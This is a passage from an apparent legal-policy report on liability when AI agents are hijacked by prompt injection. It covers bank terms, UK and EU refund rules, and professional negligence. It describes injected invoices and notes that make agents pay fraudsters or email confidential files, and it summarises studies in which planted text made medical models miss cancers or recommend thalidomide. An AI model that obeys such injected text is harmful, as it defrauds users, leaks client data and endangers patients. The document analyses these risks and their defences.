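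The bank told Hong that it blocks agents that try to log in with a customer's credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. Under JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of Use*, unauthorised use includes using "AI agents or agentic AI" and other tools designed to get around its restrictions.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that Bank of America and Citi were also restricting agents and that Morgan Stanley had begun to block them. Bank insiders described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without the user's instructions. Many banks couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. Most had allowed, or were moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

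Few people seem to have been affected. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, told Reuters in an interview that the broker was blocking agents but "it's not many", because people weren't yet using them in their financial lives (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*).

Blocking agents prevents losses, and limiting them to read-only access prevents most losses. But a bank that can't reliably tell an agent from a person will miss some agents. If one of those is hijacked and makes a payment, the bank still has to decide whether to refund the customer.

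### November: the new terms

Several banks have answered this question in their contracts. In November, Citi (2026) added a section on customers' use of outside AI agents to its online user agreement. The notice at the top of the agreement says that the new terms caution against such use and cover "your responsibility for the actions of third-party AI agents". The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) says that the terms treat everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. It adds that PNC and Citizens had joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in changing their terms. Collins (2026) summed up the message to customers as "they're on their own" in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

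Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The full clause seems stronger. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes it as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Faisal also reports that the bank disclaims any duty to monitor agents, including when they act on manipulated inputs such as injected instructions. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves and keep evidence of doing so, and they remain responsible for its acts until they tell the bank.

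Wells Fargo's November terms apply much the same rule to software that the bank already applied to people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for all actions their representatives take in the account, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits it. Extending this approach to software helps the bank's legal argument, because it treats the agent like a relative who was given a debit card rather than a criminal using malware.

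### December: regulators take an interest

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. Neither report describes a ruling against a bank. Lawyers expect private lawsuits as well, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

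### Can a bank's terms override the Act?

The 1978 Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Benton adds that an agreement can't make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. Faisal quotes Wells Fargo's clause as applying "subject to applicable law or regulation".

The new terms probably make very little difference to consumers. If the thief's $4,000 transfer is unauthorised under the Act, a bank can't make the customer pay for it by "deeming" it authorised. If she furnished access within the meaning of the Act, she had no right to a refund even without the new terms. The courts still have to decide what "furnished" means, and a bank can't settle that with its own definition.

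The terms may still matter in practice. They give the bank evidence that the customer knew the risks of connecting an agent, although her carelessness isn't supposed to count against her. More importantly, a customer who reads that she is responsible for her agent may never ask for a refund she is entitled to. In 2024, the CFPB warned that putting unenforceable terms in a consumer contract could be illegal deception, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. State regulators can make a similar argument under state law, though the largest banks have federal charters and may dispute how far a state can regulate them.

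Courts may also get few chances to interpret the Act. Under Wells Fargo's agreement, most disputes go to binding arbitration and customers give up class actions. Arbitrators' decisions usually stay private and don't bind later courts, so one customer's win might not help anyone else. California isn't a party to such agreements, so a case brought by the state could produce the first public ruling.

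The Act doesn't protect businesses, and Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's agreement says so. But Article 4A, with a few exceptions, prevents a bank from using an agreement to escape its rules on security procedures and refunds. If an order was unauthorised and the security procedure was unreasonable, as in *Patco*, a term holding the customer responsible shouldn't protect the bank. The bank would reply that the term doesn't change those rules, because a customer who agrees to be bound by whatever the agent orders has authorised the order. That argument is strong when a business deliberately set up the agent to pay invoices.

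### Who should bear the loss?

Banks can reasonably object to refunding every such payment. In the $4,000 example, the bank received a correct password and a clear order, and it never saw the text that hijacked the agent. The customer chose the agent and decided what it could do, and the developer trained it. Neither would have much reason to be careful if the bank always had to refund the money. Some customers might also blame an agent for purchases they regretted. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that banks haven't worked out how to confirm that an agent has authority or who absorbs the loss when it makes a mistake.

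Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long answered similar complaints about other kinds of payment fraud by arguing that banks design the payment system, see fraud across millions of accounts and can spread the losses, while one household can't. They also argue that banks invest more in security when they have to pay for its failures. The same reasoning applies to agents, because a bank can stop a theft without inspecting the model. When it sees that a customer is about to send $4,000 to an account she has never paid before, it can hold the money until she confirms the payment in the bank's own app. Planted text can't get past that check unless the agent also controls the app.

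The banks' argument about incentives is strongest for customers who remove such checks. If the bank asks the customer to confirm each new payee and she lets the agent answer for her, she has disabled the check herself, though Regulation E generally doesn't let the bank hold her liable for carelessness. The argument is weaker where the bank never offered a check. A bank that can't tell agents from people has good reason to slow down unusual payments, but that doesn't justify making the customer bear the loss when the bank lets one through.

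Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act. In 2024, Democrats introduced the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, which would have extended the existing law's protection to wires and to payments that a fraudster induces a consumer to make, but Congress didn't pass it. In a new version, Congress would need to specify whether the protection also applies when a fraudster deceives the consumer's agent without contacting the consumer.

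## Do British and European fraud refunds cover a deceived agent?

A very small business has better protection in Britain than in the United States, because British refund rules treat it much like a consumer. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 cover refunds for unauthorised payments. Since October 2024, a separate scheme has made banks refund many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the customer into sending the money. A business whose agent followed injected instructions may get neither refund, because the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment and that the fraudster deceived only software. The EU has similar rules on unauthorised payments but far less protection for authorised ones. No court, ombudsman or regulator in Britain or the EU appears to have decided a case about injected instructions.

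### Did the business consent?

Under the 2017 Regulations, the payer must consent in the form agreed with the bank, and consent given in advance can cover a series of payments. If the payer did not consent, the bank must refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion. Banks can negotiate weaker terms with larger companies, but not with consumers, small charities or microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million).

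Suppose the agent in the invoice case paid a false invoice for £950 into a new account. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose recipients. If the owner gave the agent only the narrower authority, the payment fell outside it. If the owner gave it the wider discretion, the bank has the better argument that the payment was authorised. The user in the dinner example has an easier case, because he hadn't authorised any payment to a stranger.

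The bank will reply that it never saw the owner's instructions to the agent and received an order in the agreed form. In ordinary agency law, apparent authority might protect it. But under the Regulations the bank must prove that the payer consented, and a record showing that someone used the right login isn't necessarily enough. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. He has in mind agents that hallucinate or go too far in pursuing a goal. A customer whose agent was hijacked should have a stronger case than a customer whose agent made one of those errors, because a criminal chose the payee.

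### Who passed the security check?

Strong customer authentication rules require people to confirm online payments with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. For most online transfers, the confirmation must also be tied to a particular amount and payee. Banks can skip the check in some cases, for example when the customer has listed the payee as trusted, but a £950 transfer to a new account would normally need it.

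Somebody or something must therefore have confirmed the payment. If the owner tapped "approve" in the bank's app, the payment was probably authorised. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* explains that customers usually consent at this moment, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the payment details. If the agent confirmed the payment itself, perhaps by reading a code from the owner's messages, the bank can show that the check worked but not that any person agreed to the payee. Coyle also notes that the bank must generally refund the customer if it skipped a check it should have made.

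These rules are about to become more flexible. In its July consultation, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026), HM Treasury says strong customer authentication has reduced fraud but also caused burdensome delays. The government has committed to revoking the current authentication regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and payment firms, can write its own. If the FCA lets agents confirm payments, it will have to decide what an agent's confirmation proves about the customer's consent.

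### When carelessness costs the customer the refund

A customer can lose the refund for an unauthorised payment through gross negligence, for example in failing to keep login details safe. The bank must prove gross negligence, which the FCA's guidance describes as a "very significant degree of carelessness". Otherwise the customer loses at most £35, and only if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login.

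A bank might call it grossly negligent to give an agent the account password. In a decision Coyle cites, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, found that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN may make the resulting payments authorised. But she adds that the ombudsman often upholds complaints when the pattern of payments suggests fraud. An owner who gave a well-known agent a £1,000 limit has been fairly careful, and would be easier to defend than one who stored the password in an untested agent with no limit after the bank had warned against it.

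### The scheme for authorised payments

The Payment Systems Regulator, which the government is merging into the FCA, created the APP scheme for bank transfers within the UK. It doesn't cover card payments or money sent abroad. Consumers, small charities and microenterprises qualify, so the business in the invoice case is eligible. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*, the scheme caps refunds at £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so a business that lost £95 to a false invoice could get nothing back.

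Customers must meet a standard of caution. They should take notice of specific warnings from their bank or the authorities, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and report the crime to the police or let the bank do so. A bank can refuse a refund for failing to meet this standard only if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent. Neither the excess nor the standard of caution applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam.

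The first part assumes that a person reads the warning. British banks usually check whether the name on a new payee's account matches the name the customer entered, and the thief's account probably wouldn't match the supplier's. If the agent dismissed the warning, the bank would say the business ignored it, while the owner would say nobody at the business saw it. A court or ombudsman would probably want to know whether the owner had chosen to let the agent answer the bank's warnings.

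The table follows the £950 through each possible classification. It assumes that the bank deducts the full excess and that nobody stole the login.

| Classification | Business recovers | Who pays the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, and the business was not grossly negligent | £950 | The business's bank |
| Unauthorised, but the business was grossly negligent with its login | Nothing | Nobody |
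| Authorised, and covered by the APP scheme | £850 | £425 from each bank |
| Authorised, but outside the APP scheme | Nothing | Nobody |

### Can a fraudster deceive a consumer by fooling software?

The APP scheme applies when a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to someone they didn't intend to pay, or for a purpose they didn't intend. "Consumer" here includes small businesses. RUSI observes that the rules don't make clear what happens when the fraudster manipulates software instead.

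The bank's reading is the more literal one. The owner never saw the invoice, so the thief didn't persuade the owner of anything. An English judge said in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe that something false is true, and criminal courts later had trouble applying this to people who cheated machines. Parliament addressed the problem in the Fraud Act 2006, which allows a false representation to be made to a device even if no human is involved. The APP scheme has no such provision, and the bank can argue that the regulator could have copied the one in the Act.

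Three arguments support the opposite reading. A company can be deceived only through whoever or whatever reads its invoices, and if a bookkeeper had fallen for the same invoice, most people would accept that the thief had deceived the business. The part of the definition about the intended recipient also fits, because the owner meant to pay the supplier. Finally, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the regulator to set up refunds, describes the payments to be covered as those made after "fraud or dishonesty", without specifying whom the fraudster had to deceive.

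The business can also accuse the bank of inconsistency. To avoid a refund for an unauthorised payment, the bank must treat the agent's payment as the owner's own act. It then seems unfair for the bank to treat the agent as separate from the owner when deciding who was deceived. The bank could reply that the law can attribute a tool's actions to its user without treating the tool as having beliefs. That is logically sound, but it would produce odd results. An owner who never had a chance to spot the fraud would get nothing, while one who approved the false invoice after a quick glance would probably get £850, since a glance is careless but hardly grossly negligent.

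A case described by RUSI shows how small the distinction can be. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copycat shops, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers. If a customer followed such a recommendation and paid by bank transfer, the fraudsters would have fooled the software and then the customer, and the scheme would surely apply. It is difficult to see why the customer should lose that protection by letting the software make the payment as well.

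The broader reading is probably better, but it may not prevail. Coyle warns that such losses may fall into a "liability gap" unless the law changes. The Financial Ombudsman Service may be the first to decide. It decides complaints from consumers and microenterprises by what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking the law into account, so it has more freedom than a court to avoid the odd results.

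Paying by credit card avoids some of this difficulty. Coyle notes that card issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed charge while they investigate, so the customer doesn't have to go without the money.

### Should the bank have asked questions?

A business that gets no refund might sue its bank for carrying out a suspicious order. The leading case is *Philipp v Barclays* (2023). Fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping the authorities to protect their savings, and in 2018 she told Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have realised she might be a victim of fraud and held back the payments.

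The Supreme Court rejected that argument. If a customer personally gives a clear instruction, the bank must normally carry it out promptly and has no duty to consider whether the customer is making a mistake. The court left Mrs Philipp only a possible claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recover the money.

But the court kept an older duty for orders that come through an agent. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that someone with power to operate a company's account is ordering a payment to defraud the company, it must check with the company before paying. Lord Leggatt reasoned that no customer authorises an agent to steal from them, and that a bank with good reason for suspicion can't rely on the agent's apparent authority.

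It is unclear how this distinction applies to a hijacked AI agent. The bank would argue that software is a tool, so the business itself gave the order. It would also argue that an agent fooled by an invoice is much more like Mrs Philipp than like a crooked director. The business would answer that Mrs Philipp chose which accounts to pay, but nobody at the business chose the thief's account. If the bank's duty depends on the agent's authority, it shouldn't matter whether the agent exceeded that authority through dishonesty or because someone deceived it.

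The business seems to have the stronger argument in principle, but it would still lose on the facts of the invoice case, because a £950 payment in a supplier's name gives a bank little reason for suspicion. The argument would be stronger if the bank could see that software was operating the account, and the software began sending most of the balance to new payees in the middle of the night. Banks that learn to recognise agents will therefore find it harder to say that they noticed nothing. According to HM Treasury, payment firms can also delay some payments for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect APP fraud and need to contact the customer.

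### The EU's current refund rules

Britain's 2017 Regulations are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, passed in 2015, so the arguments about consent are much the same. Under the directive, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day and must prove that a disputed payment was authorised. The customer bears up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank and a business customer can agree different rules on proof and on how losses are shared, though a member state may give microenterprises the same protection as consumers.

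The Court of Justice of the European Union strengthened customers' position in October 2026 (*Payment services*, 2026). A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to take about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her immediately anyway. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but it would have to prove gross negligence. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

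If a payment by a hijacked agent is unauthorised, a European customer who gave the agent a password should get a refund before any dispute over whether the customer was careless. The bank will probably argue that the payment was authorised. The Directive has no equivalent of Britain's APP scheme, so a customer who loses that argument usually gets no refund under EU law.

### What the new EU regulation would change

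The EU is about to replace most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text negotiators agreed in April. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is listed for 14 December. Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from late 2028.

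Under Article 49, a payment isn't authorised if it was "initiated or modified by a third party" acting without the user's consent. A customer could argue that a thief who plants a new account number has modified the payment. The bank would reply that the thief modified only the invoice, before any payment order existed. If every payment a person made on a fraudster's false invoice counted as unauthorised, the legislators wouldn't have needed a separate article on authorised fraud. The bank's reply is strong in the invoice case but weaker in the dinner example, where the planted note caused a transfer the user had never asked for.

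The separate rule, Article 59, gives consumers a full refund only if a fraudster manipulated them by posing as their own bank through channels that appear to be the bank's. The consumer must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and must not have been grossly negligent. The rule doesn't cover the invoice case, because the victim is a business and the thief posed as a supplier. A private user whose agent obeyed an email faked to look like it came from their bank would come closer to qualifying, but would face the same problem as under the British rules, because the fraudster manipulated the agent rather than the consumer.

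The new rules will also undo part of what customers won in October. Under Article 56, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. A customer who gave an agent the password might then have to wait, although the bank must ask for the customer's account of events before reaching a conclusion.

A defrauded business's best chance of a refund may come from the name-check rules. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee's name with the account number for euro transfers, and the Regulation will extend the check to all credit transfers. If a bank gets the check wrong and money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the customer, whether a business or a consumer, and nobody has to prove deception. But the bank wouldn't owe this refund if it gave a correct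 warning and the agent ignored it.

### Agents that pay through a licensed service

The developer could bear the loss if it is licensed as a payment initiation service, which sends orders to the customer's bank with the customer's consent. The new Regulation forbids such a service from changing the payee or the amount. If the service is liable for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and the service must compensate the bank. The service must also prove that its own part of the payment was authorised. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard takes a similar view of British law, saying that a licensed service would remain responsible for its systems even when they act autonomously.

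The bank has no such claim when an agent logs in to its website with the customer's password. This gives banks a reason to insist on licensed services and developers a reason to avoid becoming one.

The Regulation also generally prevents a bank from restricting payments through a licensed service to a list of approved payees unless the bank's own website or app has the same restriction, so the list may have to come from the service or the customer. Customers will, however, be able to set spending limits. An increase made online takes effect after four hours by default, which should stop a hijacked agent from raising the limit and emptying the account at once.

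### When online platforms must pay the bank

The Regulation will also make online platforms share some losses. René Repasi, who negotiated it for the Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* that platforms where a fraud started would "in certain cases" have to reimburse banks that had refunded customers. According to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*, this applies if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

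This could matter if a thief planted instructions in a product review or on a marketplace page. A bank that traced a fraud to the page would have to report it to the platform, which could be liable for later thefts if it did nothing. But this would not help the first victims, whose losses would come before any report. The platform would also be liable to the bank, not the customer. If the bank owes no refund because the agent's payment was authorised, it has nothing to recover from the platform, and the customer would have to seek compensation from someone else.

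### What officials have said about agents

British officials have acknowledged the problem but not settled it. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA, in its March priorities for payment firms, promised to consider with the Treasury whether the rules need to change for agents. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led a review of AI in retail finance and recommended what Pinsent Masons calls an "agentic supervisory model". Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and a clear allocation of liability. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government's plan for AI in financial services identifies uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption.

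PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported on 3 December that European regulators had signalled that the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on technology risks in finance, could apply to specialist AI companies. Such oversight might make the models that banks use more secure, but it wouldn't give a defrauded customer a refund.

The Treasury's July consultation comes closest to addressing the invoice case. The Treasury concedes that the 2017 Regulations predate AI and asks whether provisions such as those on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It does not include the APP scheme among these examples. If the Treasury decided that an agent's payments count as authorised whenever the customer set up the agent, more victims would depend on that scheme, and the regulator would need to extend its definition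 to cover fraudsters who deceive a consumer's software.

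## What does a professional owe when an assistant is hijacked?

The injured patient in the clinic case would probably sue the professional for negligence, as would a client whose lawyer's AI assistant has emailed a confidential file to a stranger. Bank refund rules don't help either of them. A doctor, lawyer or financial adviser must work with the skill and care of a competent member of the profession, even when software does part of the job. The developer may also be liable for the patient's injury if the assistant was defective. No court appears to have decided whether a professional is negligent when an assistant obeys injected instructions, so the argument has to start from how courts judge professionals in general.

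### Who decides what competent means?

In England, the basic test for professional negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy, which sets off a seizure, with no muscle relaxant and very little restraint, and he suffered fractures. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would accept what he did as proper. The hospital won. Courts have since applied the test to other professions.

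The House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a judge can reject experts' view that a professional acted properly if that view has no logical basis, for example because they never weighed the risks against the benefits. Judges rarely do this in medical cases, but one of the decisions the Lords relied on is a useful guide to agents. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson, Stokes & Master* (1984), a lender's solicitors in Hong Kong gave the seller's solicitor the money for a property in return for his promise to send the deeds later. He disappeared with the money. Almost every firm in Hong Kong worked this way, but the Privy Council still held the lender's solicitors negligent, because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid. A firm that lets an agent act unchecked on strangers' documents may likewise be held negligent, even if other firms do the same.

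In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a doctor was negligent after hearing expert witnesses explain what doctors customarily do. Courts have traditionally treated that custom as the standard. A rare exception was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

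In May 2024, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, moved away from custom in defining reasonable medical care. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes the new definition as care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, juries can now sometimes override customs that fall short of contemporary standards. But a Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it, and Patient Safety Learning's *A new legal standard for medical malpractice in the USA* (2025) notes that states may do so at different times and to varying degrees. A doctor who trusts an assistant because colleagues do will therefore be safer from liability in some states than in others.

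### Two studies of hijacked medical AI

Experts in the clinic case would probably discuss two studies. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the image, in the image before it or in the accompanying prompt. Some of the text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. They ran 594 attacks and counted how often each model missed the cancer.

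| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Newer models have since superseded all four, and even without an attack they missed too many cancers for a careful radiologist to rely on them. To protect the models, the researchers told them to behave ethically, added a second copy of the model to look for malicious content, and tried both together. None of this worked for three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions.

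*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025, tested whether injected instructions could make models give patients unsafe advice. The researchers wrote 12 conversations and ran each one three times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, with and without an injection. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 runs with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one. In 75 of the runs with an injection, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

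A smaller test gave stronger models the case of a pregnant patient with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Newer models have replaced all six models in this study too.

The researchers put their instructions into the patient's own messages, as malicious code in a browser might. A model has more reason to follow instructions from its user than from another clinic's record, so these figures probably overstate the danger to the medication assistant. But a planted record can do harm without containing any instruction. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study of nine leading models, which found that they can repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes as if they were true.

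### What should the doctor have checked?

Suppose the patient in the clinic case takes warfarin, the planted text adds daily ibuprofen, and the doctor renews everything on the list. A doctor who overlooks such a well-known dangerous combination is probably careless, whoever added the drug.

Planted text that raised the warfarin dose and attributed the change to a hospital would be harder to notice, because hospitals do adjust warfarin doses. But medication lists contained mistakes long before AI, and doctors have a routine for finding them, called medicines reconciliation, in which someone compares the list with what the patient actually takes and sorts out any differences. English guidelines and American hospital accreditation rules both call for it, especially when patients move between hospitals and other care. A doctor who asked the patient about the new dose, or looked at the latest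 clotting test, would probably have caught the error. The patient wouldn't have to prove that the doctor knew anything about prompt injection.

Some doctors would have a good defence. In an emergency, with an unconscious patient and no family to ask, most experts would probably support a doctor who relied on the list. The doctor might also have been unable to see that the assistant had changed the entry, and the fault may then lie with whoever set up the system.

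### When is the hospital liable?

A hospital is liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, even if the doctor did nothing wrong. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals owe patients duties of their own, including keeping equipment safe and adopting policies to ensure good care. English hospitals must also run a reasonably safe system.

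Buying a vulnerable assistant isn't automatically negligent, because every model is vulnerable to some extent, but it would be careless to buy one without asking how well it resists injected instructions. By July 2026, researchers were studying such attacks even on tools that advise surgeons (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*), so a hospital could hardly claim that the problem was unknown in medicine. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends several layers of protection once a model is in use. In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires health organisations to assess the clinical risks of new software before they deploy it. If the assessment didn't consider false entries in outside records, a patient's lawyer would cite that omission.

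The patient's best argument is probably about how the clinic configured the assistant. The clinic could have set it to hold changes to high-risk drugs until a clinician accepted them, and to label each entry with its source. If the product offered these settings and the clinic switched them off to save time, a court would want a good reason.

English patients might try to hold a hospital liable without proving that the hospital itself was careless. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a girl suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that schools and hospitals, which take vulnerable people into their care, can be liable when a contractor negligently performs a task that the school or hospital had undertaken to do. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expanded its discussion of such "non-delegable"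 duties in its final statement on AI harms.

This rule is awkward to apply to software, which can't be negligent. The patient would have to show that the supplier was negligent and that the hospital had delegated part of the patient's care to it, rather than just buying equipment. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), an employer wasn't liable for a hidden flaw in a tool, even though the maker had been careless, because the employer had bought it from a reputable supplier. Parliament later changed the law on this, but only for employees. A company that runs the assistant from its own servers every day resembles the swimming contractor more than the toolmaker did, so the patient has an arguable case.

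### What if the developer warned the doctor?

Under the American "learned intermediary" rule, a company that adequately warns the doctor about a prescription drug needn't also warn the patient. Most states follow the rule, and many courts apply it to medical devices. The developer of a medication assistant would probably argue that the rule applies to software too.

The warning would have to be useful. A line in the terms of use that the assistant may make mistakes tells a doctor very little. A better warning would explain that text in outside records can alter the medication list, and would say which changes to confirm. If the doctor ignored such a warning, the patient would have a weaker claim against the developer for failing to warn and a stronger one against the doctor, but could still argue that the assistant's design was defective.

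A developer that gave an inadequate warning may still be liable when a doctor makes a mistake. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a risky way, and the patient lost her forearm. Wyeth, the manufacturer, blamed the clinician, who had ignored parts of the label. The jury held Wyeth liable because the label hadn't warned strongly enough against that method, and the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

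A developer should probably warn the hospital as well. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, and that warning the surgeon wasn't enough. The same reasoning suits an AI assistant, because the hospital sets its permissions. England has no separate rule of this kind, but in the hip case, *Wilkes v DePuy*, the High Court considered the information given to surgeons when deciding whether the product was defective.

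### A law firm's leaked file

The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) gives English lawyers direct guidance. It covers two cases in which lawyers had put fake citations before a court. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check it against authoritative sources. They compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work and cited a Solicitors Regulation Authority rule that solicitors remain accountable for work others do on their behalf. The court was dealing with professional discipline, not compensation, but it quoted the Bar Council's warning that careless use of AI could lead to negligence claims.

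The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's model ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what their tool can and can't do, though they needn't become technical experts. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Senior lawyers must set clear policies for their firms' use of AI. The opinion isn't law, and breaching an ethics rule doesn't by itself entitle a client to damages, though courts can often treat a breach as evidence of carelessness.

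If a law firm's agent can read the other side's documents in a lawsuit and also send email, hidden text in one document could make it send the client's settlement strategy to the opponent. Checking the agent's summary afterwards, as *Ayinde* requires for research, would not prevent this, because the leak happens while the agent is still reading. The firm should restrict the agent beforehand, for example by requiring a lawyer to approve anything it sends.

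Under the ABA's model rules, lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. What is reasonable depends partly on how sensitive the information is and how much another safeguard would cost. Approving an assistant's outgoing mail costs little, so a firm that didn't do it would struggle to defend itself.

English law may be stricter. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), Lord Millett said a firm's duty is to keep information confidential, "not merely to take all reasonable steps to do so". Read literally, this would make the law firm liable for the leak however careful it had been. But the case was about a firm that wanted to work for a former client's opponent, and a court might not extend the duty to a leak caused by criminals. The firm would also cite *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), in which the High Court rejected a claim for breach of confidence against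 a retailer whose systems criminals had broken into. The client would answer that the law firm's own agent emailed the file, whereas the retailer hadn't sent the criminals anything.

The client must still prove a loss. Suppose the client was willing to pay up to £300,000 to settle but might have settled for £200,000. The opponent sees the limit and holds out for the full £300,000. Nobody can be sure that the opponent would have accepted less, so an English court would value the lost chance. If it put that chance at 60%, the client would recover 60% of the £100,000 difference, or £60,000.

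### A broker's hijacked assistant

American brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and runs under government oversight. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, confirms that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The chapter warns that agents may act beyond their user's "actual or intended scope and authority", as a hijacked agent does, but it doesn't list prompt injection among the risks of agents. In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, added that agents may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. The post states that it creates no new requirements.

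FINRA has since become more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported on 7 December that a quarter of member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's new report suggests giving agents narrow access, keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail, and establishing clear authority to shut them down.

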